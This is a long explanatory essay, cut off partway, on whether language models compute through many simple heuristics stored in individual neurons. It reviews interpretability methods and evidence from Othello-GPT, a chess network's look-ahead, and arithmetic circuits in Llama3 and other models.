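# Do language models run on a bag of heuristics, and are the heuristics stored in a few neurons?

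## What the hypothesis claims, and the tools used to test it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. According to the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, on at least some tasks the model gets these probabilities by adding up many simple, partly reliable rules. Most of the evidence comes from small tasks such as board games and arithmetic, where researchers can check the answers and write down a correct procedure.

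*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "226 - 68 =" as its running example. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters (adjustable numbers), continues it with "158". The model could produce this answer in at least three ways.

The model may have stored the answer. This is conceivable because the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 allow only about half a million subtractions with a non-negative result, and the network has billions of parameters. But a pure look-up table fails on every pair of numbers missing from the training text. Alternatively, the model may run one general algorithm, like the column subtraction with borrowing that children learn, which works for any pair.

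The remaining possibility is that the model combines many partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues found a unit in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that becomes strongly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the scores of the numbers in that range. As an invented extension of this example, suppose a second unit raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of all numbers ending in 8. No single rule picks out 158, but it is the only number whose score all three units raise, so the model answers 158.

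A heuristic, in this literature, is a simple rule that responds to one pattern in the input and raises or lowers the score of certain outputs, without being right in every case. A bag of heuristics is a mechanism in which many of them act independently and their contributions add up, in no particular order. In its strong form the hypothesis bundles three claims:

1. The behaviour is the sum of many local rules.
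2. A single neuron, i.e. one unit in the network's hidden layers, carries each rule.
3. A small share of the neurons is enough for the task.

Nikankin and colleagues defend all three claims for arithmetic, but some could be true while others are false. Claim 1 can hold without claim 2 if the network spreads each rule over many neurons, as one would expect under superposition (the storage of more features than there are neurons). Claim 3 alone fails if every rule has its own neuron but the task needs a third of the network. Claim 3 could also hold without claim 1, since a compact algorithm could run on very few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb. That supports claim 3 for one piece of grammar, but the count doesn't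 show whether those neurons hold separate rules.

### Where the idea comes from

The suspicion behind claim 1 predates the phrase "bag of heuristics". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on crude rules, e.g. that a sentence follows if it reuses the words of the first. This rule works well on ordinary test items but badly on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply that the doctor paid the actor. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects similar cases from vision and language. Its "shortcuts" are decision rules that score well on the usual benchmark but fail when conditions change, as when an image classifier relies on the grass to recognise a cow. Evidence from inputs and outputs can show that a network behaves on some inputs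 as if it followed a crude rule, but not how the network carries out the rule or how many such rules it has.

The phrase "bag of heuristics" caught on in 2024 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. That July, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) applied it to a small network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. It contrasted the bag with "a single succinct algorithm", but could not rule out that both were present. Nikankin and colleagues then made the same case for arithmetic in general-purpose language models. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed the bag as a useful model of neural computation in general. The essay also acknowledges that practically any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the bag has no size limit. So claim 1 is meaningful only where the rules are simple enough,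 and few enough, to write down and check against the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Checking whether a network uses particular rules requires knowing how the network is built. The models here are transformers, whose components *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes at length.

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or numbers. Llama3-8B has one token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of a running state at that position, called the residual stream. This state passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama3-8B. Each layer contains two blocks, and each block computes something from the state and adds the result back to it.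 The first block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. The state at "=" contains no information about 226 until a head copies it there. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by a large matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

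Every block adds to the state, and the last step is a multiplication. The score of "158" therefore splits into a sum of contributions, one from each attention head and each MLP block, plus whatever the starting vector contributes. (Strictly, the model also rescales the state before the final multiplication. Analysts get the clean sum by treating the scale as a constant.)

The same splitting works one level further down, inside the MLP block, and claims 2 and 3 depend on it. Write $x$ for the state that enters the block. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

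$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i ,\qquad a_i(x)=g(x\cdot k_i).$$

Each $i$ is one neuron. The vector $k_i$ holds its input weights, and the product $x\cdot k_i$ measures how well the current state matches them. The function $g$ is a simple bend, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The result $a_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and it scales a fixed output vector $v_i$, the value vector, which the block adds to the running state. (Llama models compute the activation with an extra multiplication, but the sum has the same form.) If $u_w$ is the column of the final matrix that belongs to token $w$, the neuron's direct contribution to the score of $w$ is

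$$a_i(x)\,(v_i\cdot u_w).$$

So a neuron is already structured like a heuristic, with a condition on its input and a consequence on its output. Only empirical testing can show whether a person would recognise the condition.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, and retrieved the 25 training passages that most activated each neuron. Graduate students then searched the passages for recurring patterns and found at least one for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. To study the neurons' outputs, Geva and colleagues converted the value vectors into token scores. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "each", and 68% of its 50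 strongest trigger passages continue with "each" ("when bees and wasps resemble each").

That neuron is an unusually clear example. Across whole layers, the token that a value vector favours most matched the actual continuation of the neuron's strongest trigger passage in at most 3.5% of cases, and almost never in layers 1 to 10. This is far above chance (0.0004%), but also far below what a tidy table of conditions and consequences would produce. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of claim 2. The idea of a sum has better support, because in every layer the block's top token differed from the top token of every single neuron in it in at least 68% of examples. Geva and colleagues only observed activations and did not change them to see whether the model's answer would change too.

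Ferrando and colleagues give the standard reason for studying individual neurons rather than other directions in the vector space. If every step in a network were linear, one could rotate the hidden layer, undo the rotation in the next step, and get the same outputs, so no axis would be special. The function $g$ breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own, but a feature (a property of the input that the model represents) may still be spread across many neurons.

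### Reading the running state

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. Nikankin and colleagues gave theirs the state of Llama3-8B at a given layer and position and trained it to choose among 1,000 possible answers. On prompts that the probe had not seen in training, it recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the final position, and only from layer 16 on. This suggests where the answer appears, but a probe can learn to do the task itself, e.g. by subtracting 68 from 226 to get 158 when the state contains only the first two numbers. Researchers therefore often compare the probe with a control probe trained on scrambled labels. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

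The logit lens needs no training. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) took the matrix that turns the final state into token scores and applied it to the states of earlier layers in OpenAI's GPT-2. The resulting guesses made sense well before the final layer. After "model with 175", for example, the intermediate guess was "million", and the text continued with "billion". The method works because each layer adds to the same running state, which tends to keep one coordinate system throughout. This is not guaranteed, since a network could rotate the state at every layer and compute exactly the same thing, but the lens would then produce nonsense. Applied to a value vector, the lens gives the tokens that the neuron promotes directly, which is how Nikankin and colleagues identified the consequences of their rules. If a neuron writes an intermediate result for later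 layers to use, the lens's output will be uninformative or misleading.

### Changing it

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network affects its output. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and save the activations. They then run it on "226 - 68 =", replace the activation of the part being tested with the saved one, and measure how far the output moves from 158 towards 38. The part can be a block, an attention head or a single neuron.

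Activation patching finds only the parts of the model that handle what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". A patch from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, and a patch from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that handle the language. Similarly, a patch from "226 + 68 =" into "226 − 68 =" would find the parts that handle the minus sign.

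The result also depends on which run the activations come from. Putting activations from the wrong-answer run into the right-answer run ("noising") shows which parts are necessary for the right answer. Doing the reverse ("denoising") shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer 158. Noising them one at a time changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer, while denoising finds both. If the answer needs both neurons together, only noising finds them. A bag of overlapping rules presumably contains many partial substitutes like those in the first case, so noising single neurons will tend to understate what each rule contributes.

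Sometimes a feature occupies one direction in the state and no neuron of its own. One can then patch only that direction. With $h$ for the original vector, $h'$ for the source vector and $u$ for a direction of length one, the patched vector is

$$h+\big((h'-h)\cdot u\big)\,u ,$$

which replaces the component along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. The same formula extends to several directions at once, a subspace.

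Patching takes one run per part, and a model like Llama3-8B has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution is the cheap estimate. Let $m$ be some measure of the output, such as the score of 158 minus the score of 38, and let $x$ and $x'$ now stand for the two prompts. Then

$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

approximates how much $m$ would fall if one patched neuron $i$ from $x'$ into $x$. The derivatives for all neurons come out of a single backward pass through the network. The estimate assumes a straight line between the two activations. Where the true response curves, it can miss neurons that matter, and so many studies average the derivative over several steps between the two values (integrated gradients).

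Ablation removes a part's contribution without using a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero. This is crude, because zero has no special meaning to the network and may put it in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts. If those prompts are all arithmetic, the average keeps the information they share, such as that a number should come next, and removes only what distinguishes one sum from another.

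### The faithfulness ratio

A circuit is the subset of a model's components that researchers say carries out a given task. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and compute

$$F=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all ablated})} .$$

For example, if the full model scores 1.0 on some measure, the model with everything ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit alone scores 0.84, then $F$ is $(0.84 - 0.2) / (1.0 - 0.2) = 0.8$. The circuit preserves 80% of the performance that is lost when everything is ablated.

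Arora and colleagues also run the reverse test, which they call completeness. They ablate the circuit, keep the rest of the model, and compute the same ratio, which should now be close to 0. If the rest of the invented model still scored 0.6, the ratio would be 0.5, so half the performance would remain without the circuit.

The meaning of the ratio depends on $m$. Nikankin and colleagues use the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token, while Arora and colleagues use the gap between the scores of a singular and a plural verb, so a value of 0.9 in one study is not equivalent to 0.9 in the other. Faithfulness has other weaknesses, but its main limit is that it bears only on claim 3, the small share of neurons, so a circuit with $F$ close to 1 might contain a thousand independent rules or a single procedure.

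### What "sparse" means

Writers on this subject use "sparse" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

Claim 3 means that a task may need only a few neurons. Nikankin and colleagues kept 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, in the later half of Llama3-8B and still got high faithfulness on arithmetic. They pruned only those layers, where the neurons kept add up to 3,200 for each of the four operations. Arora and colleagues similarly count about a hundred neurons for verb agreement, but they count the same neuron twice if it appears at two token positions.

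A given neuron may matter for only a few tasks. Nikankin and colleagues report that about 45% of the neurons that matter for one arithmetic operation matter only for that operation, while the rest also matter for at least one other. A task can therefore need very few neurons and still share most of them with similar tasks.

"Few neurons" can also mean that few are active at once on a single input. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or about 400 to 2,000. Most of the layer is inactive, so "few" is a reasonable description, but the answer may not depend on a given active neuron, and researchers can find out only by intervening on it.

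## Board games: local rules in Othello and look-ahead in chess

Othello suits this question because a short program can play it correctly. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

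Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on lists of such moves, with no description of the rules or the board. Their model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers, about 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Because the moves were chosen at random, the best possible output gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

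Memorizing games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on data that left out every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%.

### A board inside the network

If Othello-GPT doesn't recall games, it may keep track of the board. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in its activations with linear probes, which classified each square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but such probes can compute part of the board state themselves.

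In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to label pieces as black or white. When the pieces were instead labelled "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. Relative labels are natural for this task because they make the test for a legal move the same for both players. To get from "mine" back to "black", a probe has to combine the square's state with whose turn it is, which a linear classifier cannot do.

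Both groups then changed the represented board to see whether the moves would follow. Nanda and colleagues did it by adding a vector to the running state at each layer,

$$x' = x+\alpha\,p ,$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction for, say, "this square is mine" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They compared the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ moves that are legal on the edited board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The average was 0.10 errors per position after the edit, against 2.72 without it. Li and colleagues used a more complicated edit and got similar results, even for boards that no legal game can reach.

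So Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. A network could compute an accurate board with a bag of rules, so this isn't direct evidence for or against heuristics, though it is often taken as evidence against them. The two steps to explain are how the model computes the board from the list of moves and how it computes the legal moves from the board.

### One rule and its mistakes

Jennifer Lin (who posts as jylin04) and three colleagues addressed both steps in the July 2024 interim report that applied the phrase "bag of heuristics" to Othello-GPT. Their worked example for the first step is neuron 421 in layer 1 (the layers are numbered 0 to 7). If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, the neuron moves B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The four squares form a line running inward from the edge of the board.

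Suppose Black has just played A4 and White is to move, so "theirs" means black. If White held B4 and C4 and Black held D4, the two white discs turn black, and the neuron's update is right for A4, B4 and C4. But the neuron only detects that B4 and C4 are occupied, not their colour or what is on D4. Suppose instead that Black played A4 to trap discs along a diagonal, while White holds B4 to E4 and F4 is empty. The discs on B4 to E4 stay white, yet the neuron still pushes A4, B4 and C4 towards black.

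Lin and colleagues report that when B4 or C4 is "mine", the network takes longer to settle the state of these squares but gets it right in later layers. They didn't find a dedicated repair mechanism. They attribute the correction to other rules, some running in parallel with this one, that favor the correct answer until it outweighs the wrong one, which is how a bag of heuristics should behave.

However, a second neuron, number 377 in layer 0, suppresses this neuron unless B4 was played before A4. Three attention heads in layer 0 switch the second neuron off when B4 has already been played. The rule therefore takes two neurons and three heads, so it fits the "one neuron, one rule" of claim 2 only loosely. It also applies only to these squares. The same arrangement elsewhere on the board needs another rule, whereas a programmer would write one rule and loop over positions.

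A single rule is weak evidence for a claim about the whole board. Lin and colleagues also report that the represented state of a square often switches back and forth through layers 0 to 4, as one would expect if the model were combining many unreliable rules. But they read every layer with a probe trained on layer 6, so some of the switching may occur because the probe doesn't fit the earlier layers. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and found that accuracy rose steadily, from 90.9% after the first layer to 99% after the fifth. A steady rise is compatible with combining many unreliable rules, but also with an exact method that works in stages.

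The way the model works out which squares are empty looks much more uniform. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its token is missing from the list of moves, and attention heads can check that in one step. Nanda and colleagues found that once a square has been played, heads in the first layer write something close to the opposite of its "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.86, where −1 would be exactly opposite). After these heads, and before any MLP neuron has acted, a probe distinguishes empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. If the model does use a bag of heuristics, it needs them to work out the colours of the pieces.

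### Neurons that recognise legal moves

The evidence for the second step, from board to legal moves, is more systematic. Lin and colleagues define a board pattern as an empty square next to a line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own discs. Any one of these patterns makes a move on the empty square legal. A corner, for example, has 18 patterns, because three lines lead away from it and a move there can trap one to six discs along each. They count 1,036 patterns over the whole board.

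They then treated each neuron as a detector that says "yes" when its activation exceeds a threshold, and compared its answers with the patterns on 60,000 boards. The measure was the F1-score. Precision $P$ is the share of the neuron's "yes" answers that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of boards with a pattern on which it says "yes", and

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A score above 0.99 requires both $P$ and $R$ to be at least about 0.98, so a neuron that fires on every input, or only on the easy cases, can't reach it.

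In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a union of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such a neuron signals that at least one pattern in its group is present, but not which one. In layers 4 to 6 alone, neurons scoring above 0.99 cover 75.2% of all patterns, and those scoring above 0.9 cover 90.6%. The true coverage may be higher, because a hand count of the lines shows that the total of 1,036 includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, which are never empty. If the percentages use that total, 90.6% amounts to nearly every pattern that can occur.

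These rules are heuristics in a looser sense than the A4 rule. A detector with an F1-score above 0.99 is more than "partly reliable", and the full list of patterns is the rule of Othello written out square by square. Claim 1 holds here in that the behaviour comes from many local rules, but those rules are nearly exact. Lin and colleagues also describe neurons that are more like heuristics. These neurons respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which is a useful hint about which squares are playable, since corners and edges rarely are early on.

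To test whether the detectors matter, Lin and colleagues ablated each one on games that contain its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the licensed move by 1.5% on average and changed that of any other square by 0.03%. In layer 7, it instead raised the probability of the licensed move by 15% on average.

The contrast between −1.5% and 0.03% shows that the earlier neurons raise the probability of the move they were predicted to raise, but not that the network depends on any of them. With ten legal moves, each should get a probability of 10%. If the change is in percentage points, losing one neuron would leave 8.5%, still far above the probability of an illegal move. Overlapping rules would produce an effect this small, but so would detectors that contributed little to a computation that mostly happens elsewhere. Ablating neurons one at a time can't distinguish between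 these two explanations.

Neurons in layer 7 respond to legal patterns just as accurately, but they lower the score of the legal move. Lin and colleagues suggest that these neurons even out the probabilities, because training rewards a uniform distribution over legal moves. A high F1-score shows that a neuron reliably detects a pattern, but not how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Ablating a whole group

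A better test is to simultaneously ablate all the neurons that respond to a pattern. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2024 study. They first fitted a decision tree to every neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four successive yes/no questions about the board, such as "Is E2 theirs?" In layer 5, one of the layers where the method works best, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Short rules therefore describe a little under half the layer well.

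For each square they then picked two patterns that make it playable, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control. They set to zero all the neurons whose trees respond to the target pattern. If the neurons carry that rule in particular, the move should suffer when the target pattern makes it legal, and much less when the control pattern does. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block they found:

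| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in score (logit) | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

Singh and colleagues describe this effect as 5 to 10 times stronger. That roughly holds for the most severe failures, but the average drop in probability is only twice as large. The effect is also weaker for the 12 squares around the centre, where the neurons' functions seem to overlap more.

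I think the first column is more informative for claim 2. In about two thirds of cases, the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability after every neuron identified with its pattern is removed. Singh and colleagues accept that other mechanisms must contribute. They also found that replacing the rule-like neurons with their decision trees keeps most of the network's accuracy, while replacing them with their average activations sharply reduces it. The trees evidently capture what these neurons do, and the rest of the computation happens in neurons that the trees describe poorly, or in attention.

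Some of that remaining work may consist of shortcuts that bypass the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 on, the legal moves increasingly often become readable in an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are playable late in the game, so the network might get by with simpler cues, such as whether opposing discs surround a square. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predicted moves in this phase (0.11 errors, against 1.99 without the edit). Othello-GPT apparently runs a shortcut and the board computation in parallel, which fits a collection of mechanisms better than a single procedure.

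Two later studies suggest that Othello models represent the board unevenly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained Othello models further on small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the board, and examined how the models generalized to new positions. The models tended to rely on the set of legal next moves, treating different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that probes read a square's state more accurately when the square affects which next moves are legal than when it doesn't, and that this gap widens in deeper layers.

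Rofin and colleagues trace the difference to training. The pressure to predict the next move improves the network's representation of only the squares that matter for that move. The network learns the other squares because later positions in the move sequence use them, and because it applies the same weights at every position. These findings don't identify the mechanism, but a program that replayed the game exactly would represent every square equally accurately, so the uneven accuracy is weak evidence against the network running such a program.

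### What eight layers allow

A simpler reason Othello-GPT can't replay the game is that it has too few layers. A person replaying a game updates the board after each move. Which discs a move flips depends on the colours on the board at that moment, and these depend on all the earlier flips, so the method takes up to 60 steps in sequence. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as moves to do the same.

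Othello-GPT can't update the board one move at a time over a whole game, because at each position in the move list, a layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. If the board after move 20 is complete in layer 5, the computation for move 21 can use it only from layer 6 on, so the updated board is ready in layer 6 at the earliest. Each further move needs at least one more layer, and the model runs out of layers after a couple more moves. It therefore has to work out most of the board afresh from the whole list of moves, with many partial computations running at once.

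This makes the A4 rule weaker evidence about neural networks in general. A model with eight layers may be unable to do better than local rules that predict a flip from incomplete information, so its use of them may not show that training favors heuristics over algorithms. A compact algorithm can also look like a mass of unrelated rules when it runs in parallel.

The limit matters less than it first seems to, for two reasons. First, it rules out replaying the game move by move, but not every compact method. For example, to tell whether a light is on after 60 presses of a switch, one can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, rather than track the light through each press. Nobody has shown whether Othello has a similar shortcut. Second, the limit applies only to the step from moves to board. Once the network has worked out the board, finding the legal moves requires no long chain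 of steps, so depth can't explain why the network uses separate detectors for separate squares. The network's size might explain it. Lin and colleagues note that 25 million parameters is a lot for this game, which leaves room to store many rules, and that a smaller network might have to find something more compact.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, by contrast, a network can receive the board directly. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They switched off the search and examined the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass and still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, but it is not a language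 model. Its input is a chess position instead of text, and each of the 64 squares serves as a token.

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's chess network considers future moves or only reacts to features of the current position. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line of play, and kept the 22,500 or so that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not, since simple rules should do worst on these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The analysis focuses on the third move of the line, counting both players' moves, which in this puzzle is the rook move.

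For activation patching, the researchers made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an added or missing piece. They selected changes that altered the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weak network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

The changed square and the first move's destination mattered, as expected. So did the third move's destination, h4 in the example. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares, chosen separately for each puzzle, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. The opponent's reply in between showed no comparable effect of its own, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why.

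Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces, for example by connecting squares a knight's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Across piece types, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking heads for the wrong piece, or a random square, did little.

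Finally, a simple probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

The patching and probe results don't distinguish calculation from recognition, because stored patterns of several moves could produce both. A strong player knows many standard combinations by sight, and a network might too. A detector for "knight sacrifice on g6, then mate on h4" would have to check h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it. The probe would also succeed, because recognising the combination determines the third move.

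The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way. The rook is not on h4 yet, but the network's choice depends on what a rook could do from there. The same heads also work across different squares and puzzles, unlike the A4 rule in Othello, which works in only one place. Stored patterns could still explain this if they were general templates, built from reusable parts and applicable anywhere on the board, but such templates would differ little from a short look-ahead.

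The evidence covers a narrow range of positions. The selected puzzles favour sacrifices. In 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues follow one line of play and don't test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. They also don't explain the computation step by step, and they expect look-ahead to coexist with simple heuristics in ordinary positions. Still, if the network used only a bag of independent rules about the current position, we would not expect one connection between two future moves to matter more than thousands of others in the same head.

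## Arithmetic in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J: the heuristic neurons

Othello-GPT and Leela each learned a single game, so the rules inside them may be specific to networks trained on one narrow task. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a bag of heuristics in general-purpose language models. They used one set of neurons to argue for all three claims: that local rules add up to the answer, that single neurons store the rules, and that few neurons are enough.

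### Where the calculation happens

In an earlier study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched whole attention and MLP blocks while models answered questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" Their main model was GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters. Patching had large effects in the first layer's MLP block at the positions of the two numbers and, at the last position, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20. This suggests that early layers process each number at its own position, attention copies the numbers to the last position, and later MLP blocks turn them into an answer.

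A late block could also matter because it holds the two numbers rather than the answer. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a block that carries only the answer should have almost no effect, since it replaces 32 with 32, while patching a block that carries the numbers should still have one. They then added up the effects of all MLP blocks on a logarithmic scale and calculated the share that came from the later half of the network at the last position. In GPT-J this share was 40.2% when the answers differed and 4.4% when they were the same. Three other models showed similar drops. The effect of the attention blocks hardly changed, as expected if they only carry the numbers.

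The late blocks also seem to do more than produce numbers in general. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt ("Paul has...") and 4.2% on factual questions, such as naming the country a city is the capital of. Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 entries of the output vector of layer 19's MLP block, which are not hidden neurons, by their effect on each task. The top 400 for arithmetic shared 22–23% with the top 400 for repeating a number, and 9–10% with the top 400 for facts, which is about what two random lists would share.

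Another result links these blocks to the ability to do arithmetic. Pythia 2.8B initially had no important late MLP site for questions with three numbers, apart from the last layer. After extra training on such questions, it answered about 40% of them correctly and the site appeared. These results don't show how the blocks compute an answer, which is the question Nikankin and colleagues set out to study.

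### Four models, not all of them good at arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training. They used bare prompts like "226 - 68 =", without solved examples, so that the circuit would not include components that only process those examples. The two numbers in each prompt range from 0 to 300, and division drops the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 is 11. Each number and the answer must be a single token, which limits answers to 1,000 in the Llama models and 520 in the other two.

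For each operation they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, and they only chose prompts that the model answered correctly. How much this restriction matters depends on the model. On all prompts of this form, the share of correct answers was:

| Model | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
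| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

(Half of all the division prompts have the answer 0, which flatters the two older models.)

Llama3-8B answers nearly all prompts correctly, except in multiplication. Pythia answers only one in 25 subtraction prompts correctly, and those are probably not typical, so explaining how it gets them right may not explain much about what it does with the rest. The main evidence therefore comes from Llama3-8B, and the rest of this account refers to that model unless otherwise stated.

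### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues measured the effect of a patch with nearly the same formula as Stolfo and colleagues. Let $r$ be the answer to the original prompt (158), $r'$ the answer to the prompt that supplies the activations (38), $P$ the model's probabilities before the patch and $P^*$ those after it. The effect is

$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right].$$

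Both terms are relative changes, and the first is usually much larger. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.101 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The first term is then 100 and the second is 0.5. So a component scores high mainly by promoting the other prompt's answer, even if 158 remains the most likely token. This could have distorted the ranking, but Nikankin and colleagues report that the most important components stay the same with logits in place of probabilities.

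The circuit they found is structured like the one in GPT-J. Only a few attention heads matter, and three of them are used for all four operations. At the "=" position, one head in layer 16 attends to the first number, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. To check what these heads copy, the researchers cut the earlier attention links that could have brought information from other positions to the ones the heads copy from. The circuit worked as well as before, so each head copies information about one token, and the model first combines the two numbers at the end of the prompt.

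With every MLP block left intact, six attention heads in total are enough to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.96 on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90. The reported average across the four operations is 0.96.

Studies of arithmetic circuits in Llama-type models differ in how much they credit to attention. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, by Yu and Ananiadou, locates arithmetic ability in a limited number of attention heads, each specialised in particular operations. MLP neurons prepare features before these heads and strengthen the prediction after them. Nikankin and colleagues also find some heads specific to one operation, but in their circuit the MLP blocks have larger effects, and linear probes can recover the answer only after the later MLP blocks begin to act, from layer 16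 on.

### Down to 200 neurons per layer

The researchers then patched the neurons in those later blocks one at a time. Most had almost no effect, and the top 200 per layer were enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons per operation, out of about 230,000 in the later half of the network, and this small share is the evidence for claim 3.

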